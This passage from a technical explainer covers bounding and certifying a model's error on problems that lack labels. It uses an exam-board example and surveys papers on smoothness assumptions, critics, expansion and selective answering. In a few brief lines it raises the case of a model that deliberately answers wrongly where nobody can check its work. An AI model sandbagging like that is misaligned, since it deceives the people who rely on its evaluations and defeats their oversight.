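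The difference could also work in the model's favour. The rolling ball and the thin films show that how hard a problem is for people to mark is a poor guide to how hard it is for the model to solve. In 2024, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* used the Millennium Prize Problems as examples of questions without known solutions. Koplow and colleagues mention a reported solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They take such reports as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training data.

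A single correct solution to a previously unsolved problem would refute any claim that models always fail on such problems, but it wouldn't give an error rate. Mathematicians can check a proof once it exists, so they can confirm that a correct one is correct. But a wrong answer to a question nobody can check may never be discovered, so we can't estimate the error rate by counting the successes we hear about. The experiments also leave out models that might do worse on purpose when nobody can check their work.

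Suppose the board hires specialists who can mark half of the problems at levels 4 and 5, and they find that the model gets 20% of those wrong. The marked problems make up 25% of the examination, so they contribute 5 points of error. If the unmarked half had the same error rate, the total would be 3.8 + 5 + 5 = 13.8%. But the specialists probably marked the half that was easier to mark. Without an assumption about the unmarked half, the board still has to count all of those problems as wrong, which gives an upper limit of 3.8 + 5 + 25 = 33.8%.

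## Assumptions that lower the charge

The board's upper limit is 53.8% because it can't rule out world B, in which the model gets every problem at levels 4 and 5 wrong. To lower this limit using the same labels, the board has to assume something that rules out world B. Any such assumption restricts what the error rate can be where there are no labels. The labels at levels 1 to 3 can sometimes refute the assumption, but they can't confirm it, because world B fits them perfectly.

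### A limit on how fast error can rise

Suppose the board assumes that the error rate changes by at most 10 points from one level to the next. The model gets 10% of level 3 wrong, so it gets at most 20% of level 4 and 30% of level 5 wrong. The upper limit on target risk becomes 3.8 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.20 × 30 = 15.8%. The lower limit stays at 3.8%, because the error rate could instead fall by 10 points to zero at level 4.

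A function is *Lipschitz* if its value changes by at most a constant, s, per unit of distance. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) derives bounds from this assumption, writing the constant as L. The paper uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would have done. A website's records contain nothing about how a certain kind of visitor responds to articles it never showed them, just as the board's labels contain nothing about level 5.

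Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two types of problem. Each covered type x′ gives an upper limit on the average loss at an uncovered type x, which is the loss at x′ plus s times the distance. The lowest of these limits applies, unless M is lower still:

$$U(x)=\min\Big\{M,\;\min_{x':\,P(x')>0}\big[L(x')+s\,d(x,x')\big]\Big\},$$

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{cov}}+\sum_{x:\,P(x)=0}Q(x)\,U(x).$$

For the board's level 5, levels 1, 2 and 3 give limits of 44%, 36% and 30%, so the lowest, 30%, applies. If s is large enough, U(x) equals M everywhere and the formula becomes the full-loss bound.

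Uncovered types also restrict one another, since level 5 can't differ from level 4 by more than 10 points. But this never lowers the limit, because a route through another uncovered type is never shorter than the direct one. All the uncovered types can therefore reach their limits at once, which makes the interval sharp under this assumption. With n data points, the formula takes on the order of n² steps, whereas a general-purpose solver could need on the order of n⁵. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) traces this way of extending a Lipschitz function to work by McShane in 1934.

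The assumption is about the average loss for a type of problem, not the loss on each problem. With right-or-wrong marking, one of two almost identical problems can incur the full loss and the other none, so no useful limit could hold for individual answers.

### A test on website visits

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random for each visitor, so the researchers could hide some records and still know their outcomes. They pretended that the site had shown its less promising articles only to visitors who scored above 0.5 on a feature associated with clicking. They then used the remaining 10,086 visits to bound the click rate under rules with a lower cut-off.

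| Cut-off of the new rule | Uncovered points | Reduction in interval width at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The last column compares the intervals with those that assume only that the click rate lies between 0 and 1. The reductions in width are large, even though the assumption is weak. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so at s = 1 the click rate of a visitor at one end of a feature doesn't limit the click rate of a visitor at the other end. The bounds are narrow because the uncovered visitors were close to covered ones. Even at the lowest cut-off, the uncovered visitors fell short of the covered range by at most 0.25 on the feature that determined coverage.

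The board has less to gain, because half of its examination is uncovered and level 5 is two levels from the nearest label. With the five levels rescaled to run from 0 to 1, s = 1 means 25 points per level. The board's interval would run from 3.8% to 26.3%, 55% narrower than before.

Khan and colleagues also fitted a curve to the covered visits and extrapolated it to the rest, which overestimated the click rate. The intervals allowed for this error, and at the larger values of s they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the full random data.

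### Which limit a decision would need

Labels can show that a value of s is too low. The board's error rate rises by 4 points between levels 2 and 3, so the true s is at least 4 points per level, provided the board has enough labels to rule out chance. With 100 marked problems per level, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

A limit that is too low can go undetected until the sample is large. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues drew repeated samples from a yeast dataset. The curve they fitted to the covered cases was too steep for s = 1 in almost every sample of 2,000 cases. It was never too steep for s = 2 in samples of 4,000, but it was in 89% of samples of 10,000.

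No amount of data from the covered region can show that error is equally smooth outside it. Khan and colleagues warn that the true s may be much larger there. In the chain problems that Mordig and colleagues used, the error rate of Llama 3.2 1B rose by at most 2.5 percentage points per step on average within the training range, but by almost 7 points per step between six and ten steps. Setting s to the average slope in the training range would have given an upper bound of 22.5% on the error at ten steps, but the actual error was 40%.

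Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the decision and asking how smooth the outcome would have to be to justify it, rather than committing to one value of s in advance. For example, suppose Yahoo would adopt the rule with a cut-off of 0.30 only if at least 4.5% of visitors would click. The data guarantee this as long as s is at most 0.5. People who know the website can then discuss whether that is plausible.

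The same calculation for the board gives:

| Largest change per level | Limit at level 4 | Limit at level 5 | Upper limit on target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 14% | 18% | 11.6% |
| 10 points | 20% | 30% | 15.8% |
| 16 points | 26% | 42% | 20.0% |
| 45 points | 55% | 100% | 40.3% |
| 90 points | 100% | 100% | 53.8% |

A board that tolerates 20% error can use the model if it believes error rises by no more than 16 points a level. A board that tolerates only 10% would need error to rise by no more than 1.7 points a level, but the labels already show a faster rise. So no smoothness assumption of this kind can justify the second board's use of the model, even though the true error rate may well be below 10%.

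Shirota (2026), in *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap*, shows what can happen if the assumed limit is wrong. The study uses a source sample to help estimate an average effect in a target population, and the researcher has to state a cap on how much the effects in the two populations differ. When the cap was too low in simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value as little as 81.5% of the time for one fixed truth, and 20.6% in the worst case. Shirota recommends reporting results for a range of caps and stating where the conclusion changes. Estimating a favourable cap from the same data generally can't shorten the intervals without weakening their guarantee.

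### Distance and the size of the gap

The board has to choose a distance before it can set a limit on slope. By numbering the levels from 1 to 5, it treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. If the last step were twice as long, the limit at level 5 would be 40% instead of 30%, and the upper limit on target risk would be 17.8%. Khan and colleagues point out that when a description has very many features, most points are far apart, so the bounds become loose. With unordered categories, such as topics, the average outcome may differ so much between categories that only a large s is believable.

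The distance also has to account for everything that could change the error rate abruptly. In the hidden-formula test by Koplow and colleagues, accuracy collapsed from one step to the next when models could no longer run code. The two steps are adjacent in depth, so no useful value of s would allow such a jump. Adding tool access to the description would separate them.

Smoothness assumptions narrow the interval but can't reduce it to a single value. *TEA-Time* (2026), a study of how to carry treatment effects over to times when nobody ran a trial, proves this by adding a tent-shaped bump to any curve that fits the data. The bump is zero wherever there are observations, so the new curve fits the data equally well. If the bump is low enough, the new curve also satisfies the smoothness limit.

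How far the error can rise beyond the labeled range depends on the width of the gap, so labels slightly past the current boundary are very useful. Suppose difficulty is a continuous scale, target problems are evenly spread along it, and labels stop at some point. Halving the uncovered stretch halves the full-loss charge. Under a limit on how steeply error can rise with difficulty, the part of the charge that allows for rising error falls to a quarter, because there are half as many uncovered problems and they are on average half as far from the labels.

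Stronger smoothness assumptions increase the gain further. Shirota considers a target sample with no treated people in one stretch of the scale. A source sample covers that stretch, but its effects may differ from the target's, so even unlimited source data leaves some uncertainty about the target average. If the difference between the two populations has a limited second derivative as well as a limited size and slope, halving the length of the stretch divides the remaining uncertainty by roughly 5.7.

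A board that can't defend any value of s might look for a method that doesn't need one. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes several that change what is estimated, for example by restricting the population to cases with enough data. The board would then report the 7.6% error rate on levels 1 to 3 and make no claim about the rest of the examination.

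Lee and Weidner (2026), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, keep the original question and tighten worst-case bounds by combining information from small groups of observations with the same or similar descriptions. This helps when almost every observation has its own description, which makes it impossible to estimate the chance of treatment for each one. It wouldn't help at level 5, where there are no labelled problems to combine.

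### Error that never falls with difficulty

Many people would naturally assume that a model does at least as badly on harder problems as on easier ones. Khan and colleagues include this kind of *monotonicity* assumption in their framework. Their example is a medical outcome that rises with a patient's risk score.

For the board, the assumption implies that the error rate at levels 4 and 5 is at least 10%, the rate at level 3. This raises the lower limit on target risk from 3.8% to 3.8 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.8%. The upper limit stays at 53.8%, because the error rate in World B rises from 10% to 100%, which the assumption allows. The most natural assumption about difficulty therefore only raises the lower limit and does not improve the guarantee.

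Monotonicity can lower the upper limit if the board has labels for problems harder than the uncovered ones. Suppose specialists can mark only one more level, and the board asks for level 5 instead of level 4. If the model gets 25% of level 5 wrong, its error rate at level 4 must be between 10% and 25%. The upper limit is then 3.8 + 0.30 × 25 + 0.20 × 25 = 16.3%, compared with 38.8% if the board counted all of level 4 as wrong. However, level 5 is probably harder to mark.

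If the labels showed that the model did clearly better at level 3 than at level 2, the assumption would be false, and the board could not rely on the raised lower limit either. This could happen because problems that are harder for people aren't always harder for models.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, assume that the density ratio, rather than the error, is monotone. They suppose that a researcher has a rough estimate of which problems are more common in the target, and that the true ratio rises wherever the estimate does. In one test, they used labeled white wines to build prediction intervals meant to contain the quality scores of 90% of red wines. Intervals based on the estimated ratio alone contained too few of the scores, and intervals that allowed for any shift of a given size were extremely wide. Adding the monotonicity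 assumption brought coverage to 90% with intervals not much wider than those based on the estimated ratio alone. However, the method assumes that a density ratio exists, which means that q is zero. It restricts how the target can weight the covered problems but does not limit the error at level 5.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Monotonicity becomes more useful in combination with a limit on slope. The board's interval under each set of assumptions is:

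| Assumption | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 53.8% |
| Error never falls with difficulty | 8.8% | 53.8% |
| Error changes by at most 10 points a level | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Both | 8.8% | 15.8% |

Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, recommend this way of reporting. Their main example uses experiments with small loans in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. They assume each feature of a country's lending, such as the interest rate, has a linear effect on household revenue. Six countries give at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine of these terms, so at least four combinations of them would remain undetermined even if more households were surveyed in the same countries.

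They then restrict the size or sign of the effects, or how large interactions can be relative to direct effects. If no set of effects satisfies both the restrictions and the data, the restrictions are wrong. For example, if the board assumed a limit of 3 points a level, no error curve within that limit would fit the observed rise of 4.

One of their small examples also applies to mathematics problems. Suppose the labelled problems are either short and on familiar topics or long and on unfamiliar ones, and the model's error rate is 12 points higher on the long, unfamiliar ones. The labels give only the sum of the two effects, so they don't determine how much worse the model would do on long problems about familiar topics. If neither effect can exceed 10 points in either direction, length must account for between 2 and 10 of the 12 points. If the limit were 5 points, the two effects could not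 add up to 12, so the data would refute that assumption.

This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. Boyarsky and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't assess violations of that assumption. Without some link between countries, the outcome in a new country could be anything.

### Restricting the possible losses

The full-loss bound uses one number, M, for every unseen loss. Johansson and colleagues offer an alternative in which the average loss, as a function of the problem type, belongs to a known family 𝓛. They replace the penalty for thinly covered types with the largest difference that any member of the family could produce:

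$$\sup_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\Big|\sum_{x:\,P(x)<\varepsilon}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\,\ell(x)\Big|.$$

This version was introduced for the case where source and target do not overlap, because the version with M is then uninformative. Smooth functions are the suggested family.

Smoothness alone isn't enough to lower the penalty. Suppose the family contains every function between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 10 points per level. It then includes the function that equals 1 at all five levels, so the penalty is still 0.5 and the upper limit is still 53.8%. The board's labels rule out that function, because the error rate at level 3 is 10%, but the penalty is the maximum over the whole family, including members that contradict the labels. The formula from Khan and colleagues uses only functions that pass through the measured error rates, so the same assumption gives 15.8% there. To lower the penalty,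 the board would have to choose a family that excludes large losses as well as sudden changes.

### Restricting the possible answers

The critic method that Mishra and Liu refined restricts which sets of correct answers are plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity. For a model h and any other rule g, let

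$$\Delta(h,g)\;=\;\Pr_Q\big[h(x)\ne g(x)\big]-\Pr_P\big[h(x)\ne g(x)\big].$$

If g labels every input correctly, the model's target error equals its source error plus Δ(h, g). The correct target labels are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg use the critic's Δ instead and assume that the Δ for the correct labels is no larger.

In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, suppose the model is the height rule. If the side rule is allowed as a critic, it agrees with the model on the whole source and disagrees on the whole target, so the bound is 100%. If critics can use only height, they disagree with the model equally often on the source and the target, so Δ and the bound are both 0. That bound is correct if the height rule is true, but if the side rule is true, the model's actual target error is 100%.

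Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that some assumption is unavoidable. They argue that theirs is reasonable because the correct answers are fixed and nobody chose them to make the model look bad, whereas the critic is chosen for that purpose. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, they think the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated. This argument is weaker for a model that deliberately answers wrongly where nobody can check, because its wrong answers depend on the correct ones.

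Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Someone who later obtains target labels can therefore test it directly, but someone without them has only its record on other datasets. The tests by Mishra and Liu supply part of that record, here for models whose training did not try to make source and target look alike:

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Limits that held |
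|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, critic uses internal features | 28 points | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, critic uses final scores | 15 points | 99% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, final scores, no sampling margin | 10 points | 68% |
| Mishra and Liu, critic uses internal features | 25 points | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, critic uses final scores | 12 points | 93% |
| Mishra and Liu, final scores, no sampling margin | 9 points | 49% |
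| Four methods that predict accuracy without a critic | 7 to 11 points | 10% to 29% |

Restricting the critic to the final scores leaves it fewer ways to disagree. Like lowering s, this moves the limit closer to the true value but makes it fail more often. The four methods without a critic are designed to give an accurate estimate rather than a safe limit, and they overestimated accuracy in most cases.

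Mishra and Liu's improvement does little for target mass outside the source support. It adds the assumption that, where source and target overlap, the model is wrong no more often on target examples than on source examples. This places no new limit on how much the critic can disagree with the model outside the overlap. Their gains were small when the model's true accuracy on the target was low, which they attributed to a lack of overlap.

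All these tests used classification tasks with known answers. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work because the models' inputs and outputs are much more complex. A critic for the board would have to propose alternative answers to olympiad problems, and it isn't clear which alternatives should count as simple.

### Errors that would spread to covered neighbours

The last assumption concerns how uncovered examples relate to covered ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a strong student model that learns from a weak teacher, which labels only some examples and gets some of those wrong. In the paper's main illustration, the teacher labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabeled.

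An earlier bound for this setting, by Fu and colleagues, counts every unlabeled document as an error, as the full-loss bound does. Lang and colleagues point out that this is worse than random guessing, which would get half of those documents right if positive and negative documents were equally common. They want a bound that reflects how well students often do on examples the teacher skipped.

Their condition is called *expansion*. Each example has a neighbourhood, such as its paraphrases or the texts close to it in a model's internal representation. Let A be a set of covered examples with correct labels, and let B be the uncovered examples with the same true answer. For a constant c and a threshold t, expansion requires that every subset U of B with a share above t satisfies

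$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}(U)\,\big|\,A\big]\;>\;c\,\Pr\big[U\,\big|\,B\big],$$

where 𝒩(U) is the set of all neighbours of examples in U. So no large group of uncovered examples can be cut off from the covered ones.

Now suppose the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and let U be the uncovered examples it gets wrong. It must then also be wrong on all their neighbours in A. If U is above the threshold, the student's error on A is more than c times its error on B. Therefore

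$$\text{error on }B\;\le\;\max\Big\{t,\;\frac{\text{error on }A}{c}\Big\}.$$

For example, suppose the two rules cover 60% of documents and are always right, and the student gets 5% of the covered documents wrong. Suppose also that c is 0.5 and t is 2%. If these figures hold for positive and negative documents alike, the student gets at most 10% of the uncovered documents wrong. Its total error is then at most 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7%, whereas the full-loss bound gives 43%.

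Real models don't always give neighbours the same answer. Lang and colleagues require only that the student agrees with most neighbours on most examples, whereas earlier work required agreement even on neighbours designed to fool the model. If the student disagrees with a random neighbour 1% of the time on average, at most 10% of examples can have a disagreement rate above 10%. Their results therefore still apply if every example has a few neighbours that fool the student.

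Error on the documents the teacher doesn't label depends heavily on the student. A student that only counts words could match the teacher's labels perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", but it would then have no basis for classifying the remaining documents. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences does reasonably well on them. The labels are the same in both cases, so a bound that doesn't depend on the student is the same for both.

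Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough, in principle, to check expansion, because only the sets of errors that the student could make have to expand. They also report evidence that expansion holds on real data, but describe their experiments as limited in scope. The definition of expansion groups examples by their true answers, so a direct check needs correct answers for some of the uncovered examples.

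Expansion is plausible for the documents because their missing labels depend on vocabulary, and many reviews without the word "incredible" have close paraphrases that contain it. The board's labels, however, are missing because the problems are too hard to mark, and a paraphrase of a level 5 problem is normally just as hard. If no level 5 problem has a neighbour with the same answer at levels 1 to 3, the set of all level 5 problems has no covered neighbours, so no positive c satisfies the condition. The board must then again count every level 5 problem as wrong.

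## How small the uncovered mass must be to certify a risk limit

Suppose the board will use the model only if its error rate is guaranteed to be at most 20%. To *certify* a limit α is to conclude from data that the model's error rate is at most α, using a method that rarely reaches this conclusion falsely (say, at most 5% of the time), whatever the correct answers are.

If the model has to answer every problem, its error rate could be as high as the full-loss bound, so the board can certify the limit only if

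$$R_{\text{cov}}+q\;\le\;\alpha.$$

The uncovered mass q therefore can't exceed α, however good the model is on the covered problems. With R_cov at 3.8%, the board needs q to be at most 16.2%, but q is 50%. Adding labels for level 4 would only reduce q to 20%, so the model would have to be perfect at levels 1 to 4 to meet the limit.

### Letting the system decline problems

A system can tolerate more uncovered mass if it may pass some problems to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes language models that judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and decline when they aren't confident enough. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons.

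A system can easily meet an error limit by declining to answer nearly every question. The board therefore also requires it to answer at least a share β of the examination, and counts errors as a share of the answers given. An appendix to *Certify or Refuse* calculates how much uncovered mass there can be if the system is to meet both requirements.

Suppose for now that the model is perfect at levels 1 to 3, which make up half of the exam. To answer 60% of the problems, the system must answer problems from levels 4 and 5 that make up at least 10% of the exam. If it gets all of those wrong, its error rate is 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7%, which is within the limit. To answer 70%, it must draw at least 20% of the exam from those levels, and its error rate could be 20 ÷ 70 = 28.6%.

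In general, a system that answers a share D of the target can take at most 1 − q from the covered region. The rest, at least D − (1 − q), is uncovered. If all of those answers are wrong, the error rate among the answers is at least

$$\frac{D-(1-q)}{D}\;=\;1-\frac{1-q}{D}.$$

This increases with D, so the system does best by answering no more than the required share, β. Even then, its error rate exceeds α if

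$$q\;>\;1-(1-\alpha)\beta.$$

The right-hand side equals (1 − β) + αβ, which is the share of problems the system may decline plus the share it may answer wrongly. The share of uncovered problems must not exceed this sum.

| Error limit α | Required share β | May decline | May get wrong | Largest possible q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
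| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a 5% error limit, letting the system decline one problem in ten nearly triples the uncovered mass it can tolerate, but most of the increase comes from the declined problems themselves. The last row allows an uncovered mass of 0.75 because its guarantee is so weak that the system may decline half the problems and get half of the others wrong.

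For a known q, the same inequality limits the share that anyone could certify to (1 − q)/(1 − α), or 100% if that is smaller. For the board, this limit is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%.

### Why no method can beat the threshold

*Certify or Refuse* uses a pair of worlds like the board's worlds A and B to show that even a cleverer method cannot find the hard problems that the model gets right. A method receives labelled source problems and unlabelled target problems. It either refuses or produces a rule for choosing which problems to answer, along with a certificate that the rule meets both requirements. The method may make random choices, and the rule may use the model's confidence.

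The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the method issues each certificate with the same probability in both. Above the threshold, every certificate is false in world B, because the rule either answers too few problems or gets too many of them wrong. A method that issues false certificates at most 5% of the time can therefore issue certificates at most 5% of the time in world B. The same limit applies in world A, so the method must refuse at least 95% of the time even when the model solves every hard problem.

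This argument holds for any number of labels. The model's confidence at levels 4 and 5 doesn't change this, because it is the same in both worlds. The argument also nearly holds if hard problems are so rare in the source that the sample almost certainly contains none.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a particular model may still do well. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested certificates on groups missing from the labelled data.

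In a simulation, they calibrated a system on three groups and used it on three others. If each group counts as a type, q is 1, and no certificate with β above zero can be valid in every world. They set a 10% error limit and used a method that should break it in at most 10% of trials. On the unseen groups, it broke the limit in 27% of trials, so most certificates happened to be true even though the method's guarantee failed. It never broke the limit when all six groups appeared in both the labelled data and the test.

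In another test, on detecting AI-generated images, the result depended almost entirely on which image generators were missing from the labelled data. The system never exceeded its 20% limit when at most one of the three hardest generators was missing. It exceeded the limit in 21% of runs when two were missing and in every run when all three were.

Zhou and Wang also tried using the strictest confidence threshold that any labelled group required. In the simulation, this reduced the failures from 27% to 1%, but the share of problems answered fell from 62% to 2%. This remedy still gives no formal guarantee for unseen groups.

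### Errors on the covered problems

A value of q below the threshold is necessary for a certificate but not sufficient, because errors on covered problems use up part of the allowance. Suppose the system answers covered problems that make up a share D₀ of the target and gets a share N₀ of the target wrong on them. To reach β, it needs a further share a = β − D₀ from the uncovered problems, or nothing if D₀ is already large enough. *Certify or Refuse* proves that the system keeps both promises in every world if a is at most q and

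$$N_0+a\;\le\;\alpha\,(D_0+a).$$

The left-hand side is the largest possible share of wrong answers, and the right-hand side is the share the limit allows. Errors on the covered answers must therefore leave enough of the allowed share for the uncovered ones. If the model answers every covered problem correctly, the condition reduces to q ≤ 1 − (1 − α)β, so the threshold is exact in that case.

The board's covered problems are worth 50 points of the examination. A 20% risk limit allows 10 points of errors on them, and the model makes 3.8, which leaves 6.2. Each uncovered point the model answers raises the allowance by 0.2 but may add a full point of errors, so in the worst case it reduces what is left by 0.8. The model can therefore answer at most 6.2 ÷ 0.8 = 7.75 uncovered points. Its errors on the covered problems lower the largest certifiable share of the examination from 62.5% to 57.75%.

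A short argument by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, confirms that no rule can do better. Let μ be a model's average loss if it answers everything, and let p be the share it does answer. The answers contribute at most αp to μ, and the declined problems at most M(1 − p). Therefore

$$\mu\le\alpha p+M(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

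In world B, μ is the full-loss bound, 53.8%, so the system must decline at least 0.338 ÷ 0.8 = 42.25% of the problems. Kotte applies the formula to cases where μ can be measured from labels. For example, a 72-billion-parameter language model had an average loss of 0.24 when picking out names in news text, so it would have to decline at least 15.6% of the inputs to meet a limit of 0.10. A 3-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.42 and would have to decline at least 35.6%.

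*Certify or Refuse* gives an example in which q is below the threshold but certification is still impossible. With α and β both at 50%, the threshold is 75%. Suppose q is 60% and the model has a 50% chance of error on every covered problem. If the system answers all the covered problems, which make up 40 points, it gets 20 points wrong. It still needs 10 points of uncovered problems to reach 50, and in the worst case it gets all of those wrong. Its error rate could therefore be 30 ÷ 50 = 60%, which is above the 50% limit.

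### Choosing which problems to answer

A better confidence score would not raise the board's 57.75%. If the system could recognise and decline all 3.8 points of wrong answers at levels 1 to 3, it could answer 3.8 more points of uncovered problems instead, leaving the total unchanged.

The score matters much more under a 5% limit, because the model's error rates at levels 2 and 3 are above 5%. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the best rule for answering a required share of problems takes them in order of expected loss, lowest first, and decides at random at the cut-off. If the board knows only each problem's level, the system can answer all of level 1 and a random two-thirds of level 2, together 20% of the examination. If the system could recognise every wrong answer at the covered levels, it could answer 48.6%.

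The 57.75% figure also holds only if the board knows the model's error rates exactly. Allowing for sampling error lowers the certifiable share to 55.6% with 100 labelled problems at each of levels 1 to 3. With 10,000 at each level, the share is about 57.5%, and more labels can't raise it above 57.75%.

Finally, the system must be able to answer any fraction of the uncovered problems. The board can arrange this by choosing problems from levels 4 and 5 at random. If the system had to answer or decline each level as a whole, adding even level 5, the smaller of the two, could raise its error rate to 23.8 ÷ 70 = 34%, so it would have to stop at 50% of the examination.

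The board may still prefer to stop there, because the extra 7.75 points come from problems that the board has to assume the model gets wrong. The system answers them only to reach a larger share.

### A price for declining instead of a minimum share

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) sets no minimum share and instead assigns a fixed loss to each declined problem. If that loss is a tenth of the loss for a wrong answer, the board can decline levels 4 and 5 and face a total loss of 3.8 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.8 points, instead of up to 53.8. The uncovered mass still adds to the bound, but it is weighted by the loss for declining.

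The board can do this because it knows which levels lack labels. Kalai and Kanade prove a similar guarantee for a learner that doesn't know where the uncovered region is. The learner considers every rule in a known class that fits the labelled problems, then chooses which target problems to decline to minimise its worst-case loss over those rules. Their bound has two terms. The first is the loss for declining a problem times the residual mass, which is the part of the target that capped weights can't reproduce. The second is a learning error that grows with the cap. As labels accumulate, the cap can rise, and the first term approaches the loss for declining times q. The guarantee requires the correct answers to follow some rule in a class of limited complexity, and it doesn't ensure that the system will answer any particular share of problems.

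Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, explain why nobody can guarantee how much of an arbitrary target a system will answer. If the labelled data consist of a single problem repeated many times, a system that guarantees few errors may have to decline almost everything else. They show that the share declined on the target is at most the share declined on the source plus the total variation distance between the two. This bound doesn't help when source and target don't overlap. In an experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on both lower-case and capital letters. Their method kept accuracy high by declining mostly capitals.

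### Where sample size does matter

The main theorems of *Certify or Refuse* assume full overlap and a cap on the density ratio, so q is zero. Whether a model can be certified then depends on the amount of data and on how close the required share of problems answered is to the largest share at which the model actually meets the error limit. Halving that gap roughly quadruples the data needed, both labelled source problems to check the error limit and unlabelled target problems to check the share answered. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies both the error limit and the share answered when source and target are the same, but does not claim that the certificate holds under a shift between them.

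Zhou and Wang calculate that, with 200 labelled problems and 90% confidence, even an error-free set of answers must contain at least 73 for an exact test to certify a 10% risk limit, and at least 149 for a 5% limit.

*Certify or Refuse* proves that no sample size is always enough to certify a risk limit, even with full overlap, when the weights are unknown except for a cap on them. Suppose problems fall into a huge number of tiny types, and the model does slightly better than the limit on some and slightly worse on others. The labelled problems show which types the model does well on, and the unlabelled ones show which types are more common in the target. But if hardly any type appears in both samples, nobody can tell whether the model does well on the types that are more common in the target.

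For any sample size, some world has enough types to cause this failure. More data would solve the problem in any one such world, but no amount of data can distinguish world A from world B. Fixing a short list of types in advance also solves the problem, provided the weights are constant within each type, but it would not help at level 5, which has no labels.

*Certify or Refuse* also tests its method for overlapping distributions on real questions. The labelled source was questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), and the target was questions about news articles (NewsQA). The method had to certify an error limit of 10% with at least 60% of questions answered. It refused in all 1,000 runs for each of two language models.

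These refusals occurred because the method could not establish that the error rate was low enough. They are not evidence about uncovered mass, because the method assumes there is none. Target labels, used only afterwards, suggest that the models were too inaccurate. To stay within the 10% limit, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the news questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. Uncovered mass alone would have ruled out a certificate if q had been above 46%, but the experiment did not measure q.

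## What the bound can tell people who oversee AI systems

The board can't certify a 20% error limit for the whole examination, but it still has to decide which problems to pay specialists to mark and which model to use. The full-loss bound is more useful for choosing the problems than for choosing the model.

### Where to spend labels

Labels for level 4 would cut the board's upper limit from 53.8% to 29.8% if the model got 20% of it wrong, whereas more labels for levels 1 to 3 would leave q at 50%. In general, enough labels for an uncovered type x lower the limit by

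$$Q(x)\,\big(M-L(x)\big),$$

which is 0.30 × 0.8, or 24 points, for level 4. If the model got 40% of level 5 wrong, labels there would lower the limit by 12 points. The board has to guess these error rates before it pays anyone, then weigh each expected reduction against the cost of marking. A wrong guess could waste money, but it wouldn't make the resulting bound false.

The first few labels make the most difference. Ten level 4 labels, with two errors among them, give roughly 60% of the reduction that unlimited labels would.

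If the model failed 90% of level 4, labels there would lower the upper limit by only 3 points but raise the lower limit by 27. The interval narrows by 30 points whatever the specialists find. So if marking costs the same for every type, a board that wants to know the risk should start with the largest uncovered type. A developer who only wants the upper limit to look better would prefer a type on which the model probably does well.

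Ranking types helps when there are hundreds of small ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how much of a target consists of types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis, types with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the total. The paper also breaks the figure down by type. In one dataset from wrist-worn motion sensors, walking downstairs accounts for 8.6% of the data and each of two kinds of fall for 7.3%, and all three have too few examples by the chosen standard. The falls move ahead of walking downstairs when the researchers weight each type by how much a mistake would matter. The board could apply similar weights by giving each type its own loss cap.

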